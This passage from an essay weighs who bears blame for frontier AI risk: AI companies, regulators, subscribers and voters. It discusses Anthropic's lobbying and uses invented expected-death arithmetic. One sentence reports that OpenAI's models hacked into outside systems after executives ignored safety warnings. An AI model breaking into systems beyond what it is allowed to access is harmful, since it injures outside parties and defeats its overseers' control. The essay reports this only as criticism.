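At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked Congress for such a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that it cover risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of frontier AI in general. He writes that the size of the risk depends on the people who build AI and on "the societies that govern it". *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei also warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

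Suppose the owner of a lorry company wants a law to limit drivers' hours. He says he would lose his customers if he alone set a limit, because rival firms make their drivers work all night. His request gives the government a reason to act, and it can no longer use the excuse that nobody complained. But if one of his exhausted drivers kills a family, the lack of a law does not excuse him, since he sent the driver out. He has a partial defence if the freight would otherwise have gone to firms whose drivers were even more tired, but he would still have to show that he gave his own drivers as much rest as he could afford.

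A company that asks for regulation adds to the government's responsibility without reducing its own by the same amount. An executive deserves some credit if he already follows his proposed rules as far as he can, and if those rules would reduce the danger. Anthropic does fairly well at following its own proposals. It committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's before any law required this, and it has begun working with them. Amodei lists other voluntary steps towards his five principles.

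Anthropic's record on the content of the rules is worse. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another bill before Congress. He thinks it would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model, and could prevent stronger laws later. Anthropic said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

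A company that weakens a law cannot later blame the government for the law's weakness. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said some congressional offices had asked what the company's published ideas would look like as a bill. He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pace were too new to turn into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that nobody's draft contains everything they want, but takes it as a very bad sign that Anthropic offered this one as a starting point. Amodei asked for considerably more in his November proposals, so the criticism may have worked.

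In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that Amodei should have so much influence. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. This is a good reason for lawmakers to listen to Amodei's warnings but let someone else write the rules.

Congress may still refuse Amodei's request to regulate AI. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic, though Democrats, who are more willing to regulate AI, will control both houses from January. A refusal would leave Amodei in a harder position than before he asked, because he has told the public which safeguards he thinks frontier AI needs. If Anthropic trains its next models without the safeguards it could adopt alone, he cannot say he did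 not know they were important.

### Blame does not divide like a bill

One side's guilt does not reduce the other's, though executives and officials may each hope it does, because blame is not a fixed total to be divided between them. Compensation often is divided in this way. A court may order a company to pay 70% of the damages and a negligent regulator 30%, and once the victims have the full amount, nobody owes them any more.

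Sharing responsibility for a harm does not reduce each person's blame, whether they plan it together, as bank robbers do, or fail separately. Suppose a nurse and a pharmacist must each check the dose of a dangerous drug, but both skip the check and the patient dies. The pharmacist's carelessness does not excuse the nurse's, so she deserves as much blame as if she had been the only person on duty. If the hospital had appointed a third checker who also skipped the check, three people would be at fault for the same death, and the total blame would be greater even though the harm was the same.

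Other people's conduct can reduce a person's blame by changing what she ought to have done. If the pharmacist had a perfect record and told the nurse he had checked the dose, she could reasonably have relied on him to some extent. Similarly, if a competent public agency tested every new model, an AI company's engineers could leave some questions to it. The accord of September 2026 provides no such agency and leaves the checking to the companies.

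When many groups share a duty, each may still leave it to the others, a risk Saeri and colleagues call an "accountability sink." They fear that competition will lead companies to press for weaker rules or offer self-regulation instead, so that companies and governments fail together. In a hospital, the nurse and the pharmacist might each leave a check to the other, so hospitals make each person sign for a particular check. A law on AI could similarly state which tests the company must run and which the regulator must repeat.

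### What does a subscription do?

Paying customers provide money that helps companies to train more powerful models. Some invented numbers show how small one customer's effect is. Suppose a company takes in $50 billion a year, and losing a tenth of this would lower the risk of killing all eight billion people by one in a thousand. A customer who pays $240 a year then adds:

240 ÷ 5,000,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.4 expected deaths

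This would be far too much harm to accept in return for help with emails. But investors would probably replace most of the lost money. If they replaced 95% of it, the figure would fall to about 0.02. The replaceable capability researcher in the earlier example added 800, which is 40,000 times as many. Cancelling may also do no good if the customer takes her $240 to a less careful company. And she may use the model for something valuable, such as checking a patient's prescriptions.

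An ordinary chatbot subscriber bears almost no blame, even if the company is wrongly endangering everyone. A subscriber who knows about the danger and pays anyway does contribute knowingly to a wrong, as some buyers of sweatshop clothes do. But the sweatshop's customer wants the shirt that someone suffered to make, whereas most subscribers don't share the purpose that makes the company's work dangerous. They have no interest in superintelligence and would be content if the company never trained another model. Many also know only that some experts are worried and others are not.

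A bank or an army that signs a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars has less excuse than an ordinary customer, because it can afford to investigate the supplier and can insist on safety tests before it signs. Ordinary customers can at least say why they chose one company over another. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers. Amodei has an interest in saying that Anthropic is a good influence, but sending a message when cancelling a subscription takes almost no effort.

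Someone who uses a model to attack people, such as a terrorist who gets its help designing a virus, is the main wrongdoer, and the company that built the model is at most complicit. The company can still deserve serious blame if it knew its safeguards were poor, because the attacker's guilt does not reduce its own.

### How much can citizens know?

Citizens of a democracy share some responsibility for what their government does, because they choose it and can complain about it. People who can vote in American elections have more influence over frontier AI than almost anyone else outside the companies that build it.

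One vote is worth something if the stakes are high enough. Suppose it has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would lower the risk of extinction by one in a thousand. Voting for that candidate then saves, on average:

1/10,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 0.8 lives

This assumes that the voter can tell which candidate is better. If she is right only 55% of the time, her good votes barely outweigh her bad ones, and the average falls to 0.08 lives. She has to judge whether a licensing scheme would make AI safer or drive the work abroad. Specialists disagree about this, and much of the evidence is inside the companies. She also has to weigh the candidates' views on taxes, wars and hospitals.

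A member of the public can be expected to notice that many of the people building AI say it might kill everyone, and to want politicians to explain what they are doing about it. She can't reasonably be expected to assess a safety test. Her duty is real but light, and most people who neglect it deserve little blame. Newspapers, legislators and universities have heavier duties, since it is their job to find out what ordinary people have no time to learn. Companies that keep important evidence secret, or play down the danger in interviews, are partly to blame for what the public doesn't know.

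Citizens' main power is collective. An academic whom Stanton interviewed said that voters showed in November's midterm elections that they were unhappy about AI. Democratic leaders have joined calls for a law. If most citizens clearly wanted frontier AI to slow down, officials could no longer say they were only following voters' wishes.

### Prometheus and the fire brigade

Some critics think people pay too much attention to the builders' guilt. An inventor who says he fears his invention will end the world is also saying how important it is, which was the point of von Neumann's joke about Oppenheimer. After the heads of AI companies signed a statement on extinction in May 2023, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) warned in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* against "Prometheans" who want to profit from bringing people fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters".

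They argued that the greatest risks of technology have come from people who used their control of it to gain power and wealth. Whatever harm a rogue AI might do, they thought a "rogue human" with an AI's help would be far more likely to do it sooner. They believed that the company heads were best placed to gain such power, and that the regulations these heads proposed would strengthen their position.

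This is a strong reason not to let AI companies write their own rules, and to look closely at the armies, police forces and employers that use AI. It is a much weaker reason to stop blaming the builders, because executives at AI companies also control the technology by deciding who may use their models, for what, and with which safeguards. Critics can avoid flattering these executives by criticising particular decisions. In September 2026, for example, Basu described a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking into outside systems. If the report is true, this was ordinary carelessness, and accusing executives of that does not make them look heroic.

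Lazar and colleagues also assumed that most of the signers thought runaway AI was still a long way off. They wrote that if the industry's leaders believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, those leaders should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. Since the employees' letter of July 2026, fewer builders can say that the danger is remote, so an argument for worrying less about extinction now implies that the builders should stop. The advice to hand everything to governments is harder to accept, given the warning about people who control technology, because a government that alone had the most powerful AI could abuse it even more easily than a company could.
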